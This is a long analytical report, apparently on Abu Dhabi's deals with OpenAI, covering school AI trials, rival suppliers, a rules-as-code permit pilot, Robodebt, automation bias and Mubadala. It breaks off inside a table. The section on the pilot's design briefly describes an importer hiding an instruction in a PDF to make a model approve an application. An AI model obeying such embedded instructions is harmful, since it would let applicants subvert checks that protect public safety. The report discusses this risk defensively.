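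Teachers may gain more reliably than pupils. In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, published by the Education Endowment Foundation in December 2024, those who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time preparing lessons, saving about 25 minutes a week. OpenAI reports savings of around five hours a week from an early survey of university staff in Slovakia. The survey covered a wider range of work, but people also tend to overestimate how much time a new tool saves them.

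Good evidence on large programmes was scarcer. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 400 studies for a January 2026 report and judged that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweighed the benefits. OpenAI is studying more than 20,000 students in Estonia with the University of Tartu and Stanford, and has promised to publish the findings. OpenAI's May update included no learning results from the study.

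For the UAE, these results favour starting with teachers, giving pupils a tutor that makes them attempt a problem first, and testing them without AI. The ministry could also measure the effect of the roll-out by randomly choosing which schools start in the first year. By a standard calculation, it would need about 145 schools, with 25 pupils tested in each, to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. This assumes that 15% of the variation in scores is between schools. If every school starts at once, there will be no comparison group, and officials will mainly have figures on usage.

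### How OpenAI fits beside its rivals

| Supplier | Role in the Abu Dhabi Government | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Core42 | Sovereign cloud | More than 11 million interactions a day |
| Microsoft | Copilot for office work, and software behind TAMM | 35,000 licences |
| Oracle and Nvidia, with Core42 and Deloitte | Staff management, procurement and finance | More than 15,000 daily users |
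| Inception42 | Procurement and matching people to jobs | About 35 planned uses |
| UnifyApps | Tool for building AI applications without code | Planned for 50,000 employees |
| OpenAI | Checking applications against machine-readable rules | One pilot |

OpenAI's direct role is the smallest in the table by published scale, but many Abu Dhabi officials were probably using its models before the November signing, because Microsoft uses them in Copilot alongside models from other companies. Direct agreements give OpenAI a closer relationship with the customer and make it less dependent on Microsoft to sell its models.

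The suppliers compete most openly over tools for building agents. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) expected the UnifyApps tool to reach all government bodies by the middle of 2026. Microsoft's July announcement included an "AI Factory" for making agents, and OpenAI sells Frontier for the same purpose. Having several suppliers protects the government if one fails or raises its prices. But each platform has its own permissions and logs, so an official trying to find out which agent made a mistake may have to search every platform.

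Inception42 is in a strong position because it works with both Microsoft and OpenAI. In July it agreed with Microsoft to spread AI agents across UAE government and business (Zaman, 2026, *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations*). Four months later it signed with OpenAI for much the same market. It can recommend the one that suits a customer better or the one that pays it more. OpenAI also has other local partners. Gulf News reported in November that the UAE company Nextgen had become one.

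The federal government is a larger potential customer. It wants AI agents to support half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, a target first announced in April 2026. In late November the cabinet approved a strategy to train 80,000 federal employees and cut the time for government operations by at least half, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). Another target is to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government work by 90%, which is impossible to judge without a starting figure.

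Two days after the cabinet's approval, the government named 17 companies as the first partners in FedAI, its shared platform for agents. Al Bayan's list includes G42, Inception42, Core42, Microsoft, Oracle, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI developer Cohere, but not OpenAI. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists the nine companies that will train federal staff, and OpenAI is not among them either. OpenAI could still join later, or supply its models through Inception42 or Microsoft.

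The federal strategy also requires at least 90% of agent systems to run within secure government infrastructure. FedAI will host open models, whose weights anyone can download, on computers under national control. OpenAI's UAE service may not qualify, because the processing stays in the country but OpenAI still controls the model. Federal bodies could themselves run OpenAI's open models, such as gpt-oss, which it released in 2025. These are not OpenAI's strongest models, and federal bodies might not have to pay OpenAI to use them.

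## The initiative to make Abu Dhabi's rules readable by AI systems

Machine-Readable Government is a project in which OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against written rules. Its only known use so far is in food imports.

### Who runs the project and where officials use it

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) both leads and governs the project, according to the official statement in Gulf News, so it is responsible for promoting the system and for overseeing it. CairoScene reports that Inception42 is helping with the food-import pilot, which means it has a role in all four of the November projects, although the official statement mentions it in only three.

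The government began working with OpenAI early in 2026, and officials were already using the pilot by 2 November, so the partners built it in ten months at most. They probably started with a small set of rules, because that is quick for a government system that handles real applications. The official statement mentions only "a defined set" of policies and regulations.

The Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority is a sensible first user. Importers send it many similar applications, and many food rules concern dates, temperatures and certificates, which software can check. If an application is wrongly refused, a company loses money, but nobody loses a home or a job. A wrong approval is more serious because the food could make people ill, though inspectors may still catch it later.

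CairoScene also mentions "use cases currently active across 40 government entities". This number probably refers to the government's whole AI programme, which already covered over 40 bodies in 2025, before the work with OpenAI began, so it may not mean that this project is much bigger than one pilot.

The government plans to extend the project to construction permits, business and freelance licences, procurement, staff rules and access to government data. It has given no dates. Each area has some rules that suit software and others that don't, as these illustrations show:

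| Planned use | Easy for software to check | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permits | A building's height and distance from the road | Whether an unusual design is safe in a fire |
| Business and freelance licences | Whether the applicant has paid the fee and sent every document | Whether the planned work fits the licence |
| Procurement | Whether enough suppliers bid before the deadline | Which bid is the best value |
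| Staff rules | How many days of leave an employee has left | Whether an employee's behaviour was misconduct |
| Access to government data | Whether an official's job allows access | Whether the official has a good reason to look |

Inception42 already supplies the department with procurement and staffing tools. Semafor's *Microsoft deepens AI ties with UAE to automate government work* (2026) reports that the company has also been building agents that help officials buy goods in the right quantities and at competitive prices. If Inception42 also helped build the system that checks purchases against the rules, it would be supplying tools for both making purchases and checking them. Organisations normally keep those two jobs separate to prevent fraud and catch mistakes.

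### From a written rule to an official's decision

The government has not published a technical design. Its announcements do describe what goes into the system and what comes out, and the work in between has to include roughly these steps:

| Step | Who or what probably does it | What the government has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the rules | Officials | The list of rules |
| Turn each clause into conditions | A language model drafts them and experts check them | The format, and who approves the result |
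| Extract the facts from an application | A language model reads documents, and ordinary code reads the boxes on a form | How often the model misreads something |
| Check the facts against the conditions | Ordinary code for numbers, dates and lists | Whether a language model does any of the checking |
| Return a result linked to the clause | Ordinary code, perhaps with an explanation from the model | Whether the applicant sees the result |
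| Decide | An official | How long officials spend on each case, and how often they disagree with the system |

A language model can turn a clause such as "the certificate must be no more than 90 days old" into a condition that code can test. But it may miss an exception in a different document or the special legal meaning of a word. It might also write a condition that requires two certificates where the law lets the importer choose between them. Someone who knows the law therefore has to check every condition. They also have to record when each version of a rule took effect, so that the system doesn't apply a new rule to an old application.

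The biggest unknown in the design is whether code or a language model checks the facts against the rules. CairoScene describes "automated compliance checks", which suggests that code does the checking. The official statement describes "real-time model computation", so a model must be running while the system handles applications. Both descriptions would fit a system in which the model reads the documents and code applies the rules.

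With such a division, the code would give the same answer every time it got the same facts. It could also record which condition an application failed, so the link to the clause would show why it failed. A language model that makes the whole assessment can name a clause too, but it may have reached its answer in some other way and found a suitable clause afterwards. Such a model would also be easier to manipulate, because an importer could hide an instruction in a PDF telling it to approve the application. A model that only extracts dates can at worst pass on a false date.

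A language model is better than code at handling rules that can't be reduced to numbers and cases that the rules' drafters did not foresee. It could also let the government add new areas faster, because programmers would have less to write. For food imports, where most of the routine rules are precise, code seems the better choice.

Whichever design the government chose, a mistake in converting a rule could affect far more people than an official's mistake. An official who misreads a clause gets some of their own cases wrong, while an error in the converted rule affects every applicant until someone notices. However, the government can correct that error once and then search its records for everyone it affected, which it could not easily do for years of inconsistent decisions by different officials.

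### An invented food-import case

The product, rules and dates in this example are all invented.

A company wants to import cheese with a shelf life of 120 days. Rule 1 requires at least half of the shelf life to remain when the goods arrive. Rule 2 requires "adequate" packaging.

The language model reads the label and the shipping documents. It finds a production date of 1 August 2026, an expiry date of 29 November and an arrival date of 10 October. Ordinary code then does the calculation:

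Share of shelf life left = days left on arrival ÷ total shelf life = 50 ÷ 120 = 41.7%

The cheese fails Rule 1, because 41.7% is less than half. It would have needed 60 days left, ten more than it has.

Code cannot check compliance with Rule 2, because the rule doesn't define "adequate". A language model could describe the box from a photograph and find similar boxes that officials have approved. Someone still has to judge whether this box will protect this cheese, so the system refers the case to an official without a result.

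| Rule | Evidence | Result | What the official does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, shelf life | 50 of 120 days left | Fails, with 41.7% left | Checks the dates and decides |
| Rule 2, packaging | Photographs and a description of the box | None | Judges the packaging and decides |

The official can check the shelf-life result in about a minute, because the dates, the calculation and the rule are all in one place. If the importer could see them too, it could send a fresher batch or point out that the system had misread a date. It could do neither if the refusal mentioned only "food safety regulations".

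Now suppose that Rule 1 did not specify when to start counting. The cheese would pass if the count started on 28 September, when the company sent its application and the cheese had 62 days left, or 51.7% of its shelf life. Officials may have used the arrival date for years without writing it down. The authority has to choose a date to turn the rule into code, and applicants would benefit from that clarity even if the authority never used AI. However, a programmer might pick a date without realising that it is a legal decision.

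The model could also misread the label. If the production date appears as 01/08/2026, a model that assumes the American order will read it as 8 January, and the cheese will seem to have expired in May. Code can catch this error by comparing the calculated expiry date with the one on the label. But this check will miss a false date that a company has put on every document, which is one reason to keep inspecting the food itself.

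### Finding conflicts and testing new rules

The system could also help officials find overlaps and conflicts between departments' rules, according to CairoScene. For example, the food authority might refuse to issue an import permit until the importer has a storage certificate, while another department refuses to issue the certificate until the importer has the permit. No new importer could satisfy both rules, though each looks reasonable on its own. Software can detect such a conflict by searching for an application that meets all the conditions and finding that none exists. Overlaps, such as two departments asking for the same document, are easier to find.

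These comparisons work only if departments use words in the same way. One department might count food as "fresh" for a week and another for a month, and software that doesn't account for the difference could miss a real conflict or report a false one. The software also can't decide which department should give way, and settling that may require a change in the law.

Only one authority is known to be using the system, so it still cannot find most conflicts between departments. The government has not reported finding any.

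Officials could test a proposed rule by applying it to past applications. For example, if 80 of 1,000 past shipments failed the half-life rule, and 30 of those had between 40% and 50% of their shelf life left, lowering the limit to 40% would reduce failures to 50. The cheese in the example would also pass.

The true number would probably differ, because importers would respond to the new limit by sending older food. Old applications also cannot show whether older food would make more people ill. The test is therefore useful for estimating refusals and workload, but not for judging whether a rule is good.

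The department's projects also include an "AI-powered Policy Development Programme", according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Smart Government Services in Abu Dhabi*. Such tests would fit well in that programme, but the government has not announced a connection between them.

### The limits on what the system may decide

CairoScene reports that the government does not intend the system to make autonomous decisions in "high-stakes areas" or in cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This limit is sensible, but a stated intention is weaker than a legal ban. The government has not defined "high-stakes" or said who decides whether a case qualifies.

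The limit would also allow the system to decide less important cases alone. The official statement seems to rule this out, because it keeps officials responsible for final decisions. But CairoScene reports that the system could process routine approvals around the clock. If an importer applies at three in the morning, either an official is on duty, the application waits until the office opens, or the system approves it without human review. The government could clarify whether a person must approve every permit.

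Some of the planned uses come close to the limit. A freelance licence determines whether someone may work for themselves, which is surely a matter of eligibility, and staff rules can affect a person's pay or job. The system could still check these cases as long as an official decided them. But that protects people only if the official actually examines the case, and reviewers often accept a computer's recommendation too readily.

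Abu Dhabi already automates some sensitive services through its TAMM app. Fast Company Middle East reported a claim that AI resolves more than 95% of service requests autonomously. The app's AutoGov feature renews disability cards without a form. Automatic renewal does little harm, since the holder keeps what they had, but an automatic refusal could do much more. The government plans to connect Machine-Readable Government to TAMM, and it would make sense to apply the same limits on automated decisions to both.

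The safest arrangement depends on the service. For disability cards, software could approve easy renewals while a person reviewed every refusal. For food imports, a wrong approval could hurt someone, so people should check approvals most closely.

### Whether approvals could take minutes

According to the headline of Essaid's article, the OpenAI deal cuts processing times from days to minutes. CairoScene reports more cautiously that routine approvals "could be processed within minutes". The government has not published processing times from before and after the pilot began, so the claim is still a forecast.

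The forecast is believable for the paperwork. An application that takes two days may need only 20 minutes of an official's attention and spend the rest of the time in a queue. If the system prepared cases well enough to cut the official's time to five minutes, the same staff could handle four times as many applications, and the queue might disappear.

Food safety also involves physical work. UAE authorities inspect food businesses and test samples when needed, as well as reviewing paperwork, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Food Safety Oversight Covers Imports, Local Production and Sales* (2026). A language model cannot speed up laboratory tests that require growing bacteria.

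If one shipment in ten needed a three-day laboratory test and every application took ten minutes to process, the average would be just over seven hours. The government could truthfully report that a typical application took minutes, while a tenth of importers still waited three days. It should therefore publish times for the slowest cases as well as the typical ones, and include the time applicants spend correcting and resubmitting their forms.

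OpenAI has reported a much smaller saving on American environmental permits. It worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and 19 experts to test how well AI agents could draft parts of environmental reviews. According to OpenAI, the experts found that agents could cut drafting time by up to roughly 15%, or one to five hours per subsection. Writing a long review is harder than checking a date, so the food pilot could easily save more. Savings on permits for large construction projects may be closer to the American figure.

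Abu Dhabi has a more modest target for the whole process of opening a business. It plans to cut the time this takes by 53%, according to *How Abu Dhabi aims to halve the time it takes businesses* (Varghese, 2026). The government has not linked this plan to Machine-Readable Government, although business licences are among the project's planned uses. Some steps could still take only minutes under the 53% target.

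### Whether it is the world's first

The official statement calls the project "the world's first AI-native Machine-Readable Government initiative". The claim has so many qualifications that it may well be true, but it tells us little. The project is not the first to make rules machine-readable, because governments and researchers had been turning laws into code for decades.

Abu Dhabi itself had announced something similar. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) said TAMM 4.0 would include "predictive decision processing for routine approvals and compliance checks". The department did not explain how the feature worked or say whether it linked its results to particular clauses.

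The initiative may be new in using language models both to help convert the rules and to read applications, in a live permit service that links each result to a clause. If the service does all this, Abu Dhabi could be ahead of most governments, though it has not published a comparison with other countries. Publishing the converted rules would strengthen its case, because importers and lawyers could then find mistakes in them and other governments could use them.

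### The federal plan to write laws with AI

The UAE's federal government has a separate plan to use AI in drafting and revising laws. Its cabinet approved an office for this work in April 2025, and the government expected AI to cut the time to prepare legislation by up to 70%.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a federal white paper presented at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 proposes a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws, regulations and court decisions. The copy would include the rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, two financial districts with their own commercial laws and courts.

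| | Machine-Readable Government | Federal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement | The UAE federal government |
| Rules covered | A selected set | The whole country's laws, including court decisions |
| Main purpose | Checking applications against existing rules | Drafting laws and keeping them up to date |
| Published progress | One pilot in use | A new office and a white paper |

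A mistake in a draft law could affect the whole country, but lawyers and ministers have a chance to find it before the law takes effect. They will have less chance if the government uses the time saved in drafting to pass laws sooner. A mistake in Abu Dhabi's system affects fewer people, but it can affect an applicant on the day they need a permit.

The federal government also has a National Artificial Intelligence System, which was due to become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews plans to make emirate world's first AI-enabled government* (2025). Its job is to support ministers' decisions with technical analysis, and it does not check permits for Abu Dhabi.

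The federal and Abu Dhabi projects could still be connected through food imports. Some food rules are federal, so when one changes, someone in Abu Dhabi has to update the converted version. A federal digital copy of the law could supply the new rule in machine-readable form on the day it takes effect. Abu Dhabi's officials would still need to check the rule before using it, because a federal mistake could otherwise affect their import decisions.

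## What earlier automation of official rules and decisions shows

Abu Dhabi's project is an example of "rules as code", the practice of writing a law or regulation as a program that works out what the rule requires in a particular case. This has worked well for rules made up of dates, amounts and lists. It has been much harder to decide what an unclear rule means, and to notice when a program is applying the wrong rule.

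### Attempts to write law as code

In 1986, researchers at Imperial College London published a version of the British Nationality Act in the programming language Prolog. The program could work out whether someone was a British citizen and show which sections led to the answer. But the Act uses phrases such as "good character", which code can't test, so a person had to decide whether they applied.

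OpenFisca, which began in France in 2011, is open-source software for calculating taxes and benefits. Mes Aides, a website built on it, let people fill in one form to estimate which benefits they could claim. The software suited this task because most of the rules were calculations and a benefits office still made the decision.

New Zealand's Better Rules programme started in 2018. Officials, lawyers and programmers worked together for a few weeks on existing laws, including a rebate on local property taxes. They coded the rebate, but concluded that rules written without code in mind are difficult to convert. They recommended drafting the policy, the legal text and the code together.

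Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales wrote its community gaming regulation as code, and its consumer regulator used the code to build a compliance tool. That year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Cracking the Code* by James Mohun and Alex Roberts. They proposed that governments issue an official machine-readable version of a rule alongside the ordinary text, though they didn't think every rule was suitable.

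Catala, a French programming language from 2021, places each piece of code next to the legal text it implements so that a lawyer can compare the two. Its developers coded France's family benefits and got the same results as the official simulator. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that they also found a rule that OpenFisca had left out. They could find the omission because two teams had coded the same law separately. Abu Dhabi could also have two teams separately code its most important rules.

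None of these methods has worked for clauses that need judgement. Bae gives an example from Germany, where hospitals need a minimum number of cases to perform certain treatments. A hospital below the threshold can still qualify unless insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast. Over the years studied, the share of such hospitals that qualified rose from 34% to 64%. A program that only compared the number of cases with the threshold could not have predicted this increase.

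In an Australian study of the Copyright Act, legally trained coders produced different code for the same law unless they first agreed on what the key terms meant. Abu Dhabi will probably face many such disagreements because it is converting existing rules, which New Zealand found harder.

### How well language models handle legal rules

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared ways of dividing the work between a language model and ordinary code, using 100 invented American tax cases. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. GPT-5 got these results:

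| What GPT-5 did | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 | 24% |
| Turned both the law and the case into code | 53 | 13 | 34 | 20% |
| Turned only the case into code, using law that people had coded | 86 | 9 | 5 | 9% |

The third approach also gave GPT-5 five similar cases that people had already coded. The result supports a system in which experts prepare the rules and the model only extracts the facts. Good rules aren't enough, though, since 9% of the answers were still wrong.

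The researchers then tried accepting an answer only when two methods agreed. With one pairing, the older model GPT-4.1 got 47 cases right and none wrong, but gave no answer in the other 53. A permit office could do the same and send the disagreements to officials. This would save less time than full automation, but the officials would know which cases needed their attention.

A Dutch study is closer to what Abu Dhabi is doing, because it deals with permits. The Netherlands has a public website where people can check whether an activity, such as putting up a wind turbine, needs a permit. The site runs on decision models that experts wrote by hand. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, gave GPT-5.1 the legal text and the list of inputs and outputs, and asked it to produce the decision models. On average, its versions gave the same result as the official ones in only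 51–53% of test scenarios.

That figure probably understates how well the model would do in practice, because Graus switched off its step-by-step reasoning and gave rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones. For a third of the 58 decision models he could test, at least one of five attempts matched the official version completely. But one program for wind turbine noise agreed with the official one only 30% of the time, even though its structure was nearly the same, so a reviewer who looked only at the diagram could easily have approved it.

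Language models can write code for legal problems that runs but gives wrong answers. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a Claude model produced usable code for every legal reasoning problem, with some automatic repairs, but 25.5% of its classifications were incorrect. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises experiments from 2024 with food-aid and health-insurance rules in seven American states. The researchers found that language models could help write the code but needed outside knowledge and human oversight whenever the rules were complex.

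Models can also miss problems in an application. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into tax cases, such as one statement that a couple filed jointly and another that they filed separately. The four most accurate of the six models ignored the conflict and gave the same answer as before in 63–76% of cases. When asked only to check whether the facts were consistent, the same four models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions.

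Importers' documents often disagree about dates or quantities, so Abu Dhabi should check for contradictions before the main assessment. In the study, this check lowered accuracy by at most about five percentage points on cases without contradictions.

### What newer models change

Newer models are much better at translating clear rules into code. Bae tested models current in November 2026 on a Korean rule that defines which companies count as small or medium-sized. He compared the results of their programs with his own reading of the law and with 10,901 yearly statements in which companies disclosed their status. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had the right provisions, its programs' results matched his reading 98.9% of the time and the companies' statements 89.0% of the time.

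The gap came mostly from Bae's interpretation of the rules and from the available facts. His own program agreed with the companies 89.1% of the time, so the model had copied his interpretation almost perfectly, including any mistakes in it. Some companies may also have reported their status wrongly. A government that tests its coded rules only against its own experts' answers could get an excellent score and still apply the law incorrectly.

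One difficulty was a transitional rule, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. It was outside the main text of the law, and adding it to the program raised agreement with the companies from 83–86% to 89–90%. Lawyers could also read the rule in two ways, and neither a court nor a ministry had settled which was right. The companies' statements supported his reading in 130 of the 189 cases where it mattered.

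Food rules can have the same problem. A new labelling rule might exempt goods that were already at sea when it took effect, and the exemption might appear only in a separate notice. A better model can apply the exemption correctly if it has the notice, but someone still has to make sure it has the notice and decide whether a ship waiting in port counts as "already at sea".

The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 therefore understate how well late-2026 models write code. They are still useful for choosing a design, because keeping the law in tested code and checking one method against another should help newer models too.

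### Robodebt in Australia

An Australian scheme known as Robodebt wrongly claimed money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. It used ordinary software without a language model. The software worked as its designers intended, but the rule it applied was wrong.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, but the tax office held income figures for the whole year. Staff who found a mismatch had usually investigated it, for example by contacting the employer. From 2016, a computer system instead sent people letters asking them to explain the difference. If they didn't answer or couldn't find old payslips, the system often divided their yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

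Suppose a student earned nothing in the first half of a year and received benefits, then found a job, stopped claiming and earned A$26,000 in the second half. She reported everything correctly. Averaging would still give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and the system would claim back benefits she was entitled to.

Automation let the government do this on a very large scale. It had been checking about 20,000 cases a year, and by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. It also expected the scheme to save a lot of money, which gave it a reason to discount complaints.

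The government had several warnings. In 2014 lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against his decisions nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so most people with similar debts never learned of them.

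The government conceded in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that such a debt was unlawful. In 2021 the court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. The commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

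Some of the safeguards announced in Abu Dhabi would have helped:

| Safeguard in Abu Dhabi | Would it have caught the mistake? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every result links to a clause | Possibly | No clause allowed debts based only on averaging, but the system could have cited a general power to recover overpayments |
| An official makes the final decision | Probably not | Officials would have followed their department's instructions |
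| No autonomous decisions on rights or eligibility | Only in some cases | An official might have asked for payslips, but could also have approved the average |
| Officials can test new rules on past cases | Yes, with the right cases | Old cases with payslips would have shown that averaging gave wrong debts |
| Processing stays in the UAE | No | The location of the computers has no effect on the rule |

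Testing on past cases is the most promising of these, but CairoScene describes it as something the system can help officials do, so it may be optional. Abu Dhabi could require it and compare the results with what happened in each case.

The announced safeguards do not include an appeal to an independent body. In Australia, the tribunal found the mistake more than two years before the government stopped making it. Abu Dhabi would do better than Australia if every successful appeal led officials to check the coded rule and reopen similar cases. Someone outside the Department of Government Enablement, which runs the project, would need the power to order this.

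The food-import pilot could not cause harm on this scale, but the comparison will be more relevant if the government extends the system to licences and staff rules.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Abu Dhabi's officials are to make the final decisions, but studies of other kinds of work suggest they may miss many of the system's mistakes.

Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a computer aid responded to 59% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while those without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. A food official might likewise stop looking for problems when the system flags none.

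Wrong automated suggestions can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As better models make mistakes rarer, Abu Dhabi's officials may become worse at finding those that remain.

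The evidence from government is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms, because their experiment took place shortly after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm had played a part.

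Reviewing machine-written rules can be difficult too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four attempts to use a model from January 2024 to turn short statements into code. Three of the programs were wrong, but the reviewer accepted them because they ran and looked plausible. This is one person's experience with an old model, but it supports testing the code on cases with known answers instead of relying on someone to read it.

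At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said cuts to staff and contractors made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and "report back to us". An official from US Customs and Border Protection supported human review at the same event.

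Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had good risk management and continuously monitored its networks. These conditions make sense for security, but they would not have stopped Robodebt, where nobody broke in and the system used only the access it had been given. His point about staffing is harder to answer, because if Abu Dhabi uses the time it saves to cut staff, the remaining officials may have too little time to review decisions properly.

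### An invented calculation of errors after review

Suppose the system assesses 10,000 applications and gets 2% of them wrong. That makes 200 errors. If officials catch 60% of them, they correct 120 and let 80 through:

Errors left = 10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 80

Review would then cut the error rate from 2% to 0.8%. If the officials were tired or rushed and caught only 30% of the errors, 140 would remain.

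Officials can also change correct results by mistake. If they did this in 1% of the 9,800 correct cases, they would add 98 errors. The total would then be 178, so review would remove hardly any errors overall.

At five minutes per application, the review would take about 833 hours, or roughly seven hours for each error caught. A manager might reasonably decide to review only the doubtful cases. That would work if the system could flag those cases accurately, but any wrong answer it gave with high confidence would go unreviewed.

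Abu Dhabi could measure how well its officials review cases by adding test applications with known errors. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. Knowing about the tests might also keep officials more alert.

### A fair comparison with unaided officials

Officials also make mistakes without AI. In the 2024 fiscal year, American states' overpayments and underpayments of food aid added up to nearly 11% of the value of benefits, though applicants caused some of those errors. In Britain, people who challenged a decision about the main disability benefit at a tribunal hearing won about two thirds of the time in recent years. Delays do harm too, especially to an importer whose food is losing shelf life at the port.

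This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject the system because it makes some errors. If unaided officials got 3% of the 10,000 hypothetical applications wrong, they would make 300 errors, more than the system would make even without review. If they got 1% wrong, they would make 100, so the system would do better if it made 80 errors and worse if it made 178. Whether the system makes fewer errors than officials depends on error rates that Abu Dhabi has not published.

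A fair comparison would need these figures, for similar applications before and after the pilot began:

- the share of wrong approvals and of wrong refusals, according to experts who recheck a random sample without seeing the first decision;
- how often officials change the system's result, and how often the change is right;
- how many test errors officials catch, and how long they spend on each case;
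- the time from application to final decision, including resubmissions;
- the number of refusals, appeals and successful appeals, and how long appeals take.

The sample has to be large. If the true error rate is 0.8%, a sample of 500 decisions will contain about four errors, too few to show whether the rate has improved. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 40.

Appeal figures are useful but easy to misread. Few appeals may mean that the decisions are good, or that applicants don't know how to appeal or think it isn't worth the trouble. A success rate may be high because the few people who appeal have strong cases, as could be true of the British tribunals. Importers have no reason to appeal when the system wrongly approves their food, so Abu Dhabi would have to find those errors through inspections and laboratory tests.

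## Mubadala's agreement and Gulf funding of OpenAI

Mubadala agreed with Inception42 and OpenAI to use AI for "investment analysis, opportunity identification and risk assessment", according to the official statement in Gulf News. The parties have published almost nothing else about the agreement. In the same week MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investor, put more money into OpenAI, so the emirate was both a customer and an investor.

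### What Mubadala owns and what it might want from AI

At the end of 2025 Mubadala managed $385 billion, 17% more than a year earlier. It invested $39 billion in 2025 and took in $38 billion. Its interests include aluminium smelters, solar power, international schools and luxury shops in Paris and New York. North America accounts for 44% of the portfolio and the UAE for 24%, according to EnterpriseAM.

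Private markets, mainly companies not listed on a stock exchange, make up 42%. These companies publish little, so a buyer relies largely on documents from the seller. A model that can read thousands of pages may help more here than with listed companies, whose filings many analysts have already studied. But there is also less public information to check the seller's claims against.

Mubadala's indirect investment arm placed $19 billion with outside fund managers in 2025. The staff's main job with that money is to judge the managers, for example by working out whether good returns came from skill or from borrowing heavily in a rising market.

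Mubadala's announcement of its 2025 results describes AI as an area for investment and doesn't mention using it to choose investments. A better-known example of AI use in Abu Dhabi is International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. In 2024 it gave an AI system built by G42 a non-voting observer seat on its board.

The parties have not said which OpenAI product Mubadala will use or how many of its staff will use it. The official statement specifies processing inside the UAE for ADNOC and the government's rules project, but not for Mubadala. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers Mubadala Capital, a subsidiary that manages, advises on or administers more than $430 billion for outside clients, some of whom may have their own rules about AI.

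Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the system works. Mubadala stopped publishing its annual income in 2021 and now reports average returns over five and ten years, which were most recently 10.7% and 10.3% a year. If AI raised returns by 0.1 percentage points, Mubadala would earn an extra $385 million a year, more than three times the yearly cost of ADNOC's ENERGYai contract. But ordinary swings in share prices would hide a gain of that size.

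### One acquisition, from the first documents to the committee paper

Suppose a fund is considering buying a packaging company for $1 billion. The figures are invented, and they leave out debt, taxes and dividends.

The staff first gather the company's accounts, contracts and court records. A model can put the important numbers in a table, with a page reference for each. The accounts show a yearly profit of $100 million, so the $1 billion price is ten times profit. But according to a note near the end, $15 million of that profit came from selling a warehouse, which the company can do only once. If the model misses the note, the fund will pay $1 billion for a business that earns $85 million a year. At ten times profit, that business is worth $850 million, so the fund will overpay by $150 million.

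Next, the staff build a forecast. They assume that profit will grow by 11% a year and that the fund will sell the company after five years, again for ten times profit:

Yearly return = (sale price ÷ purchase price)^(1/5) − 1

A model can build the spreadsheet in minutes, but the growth rate is hard to estimate because it depends on customers, competitors and the price of materials.

The staff then test what happens if they are wrong:

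| What turns out differently | Sale price, $ million | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,685 | 11.0% |
| $15 million of the profit was a one-off | 1,432 | 7.5% |
| Profit grows by 8% a year | 1,469 | 8.0% |
| The buyer pays only eight times profit | 1,348 | 6.2% |
| Slower growth and a lower multiple | 1,175 | 3.3% |
| All three | 999 | 0.0% |

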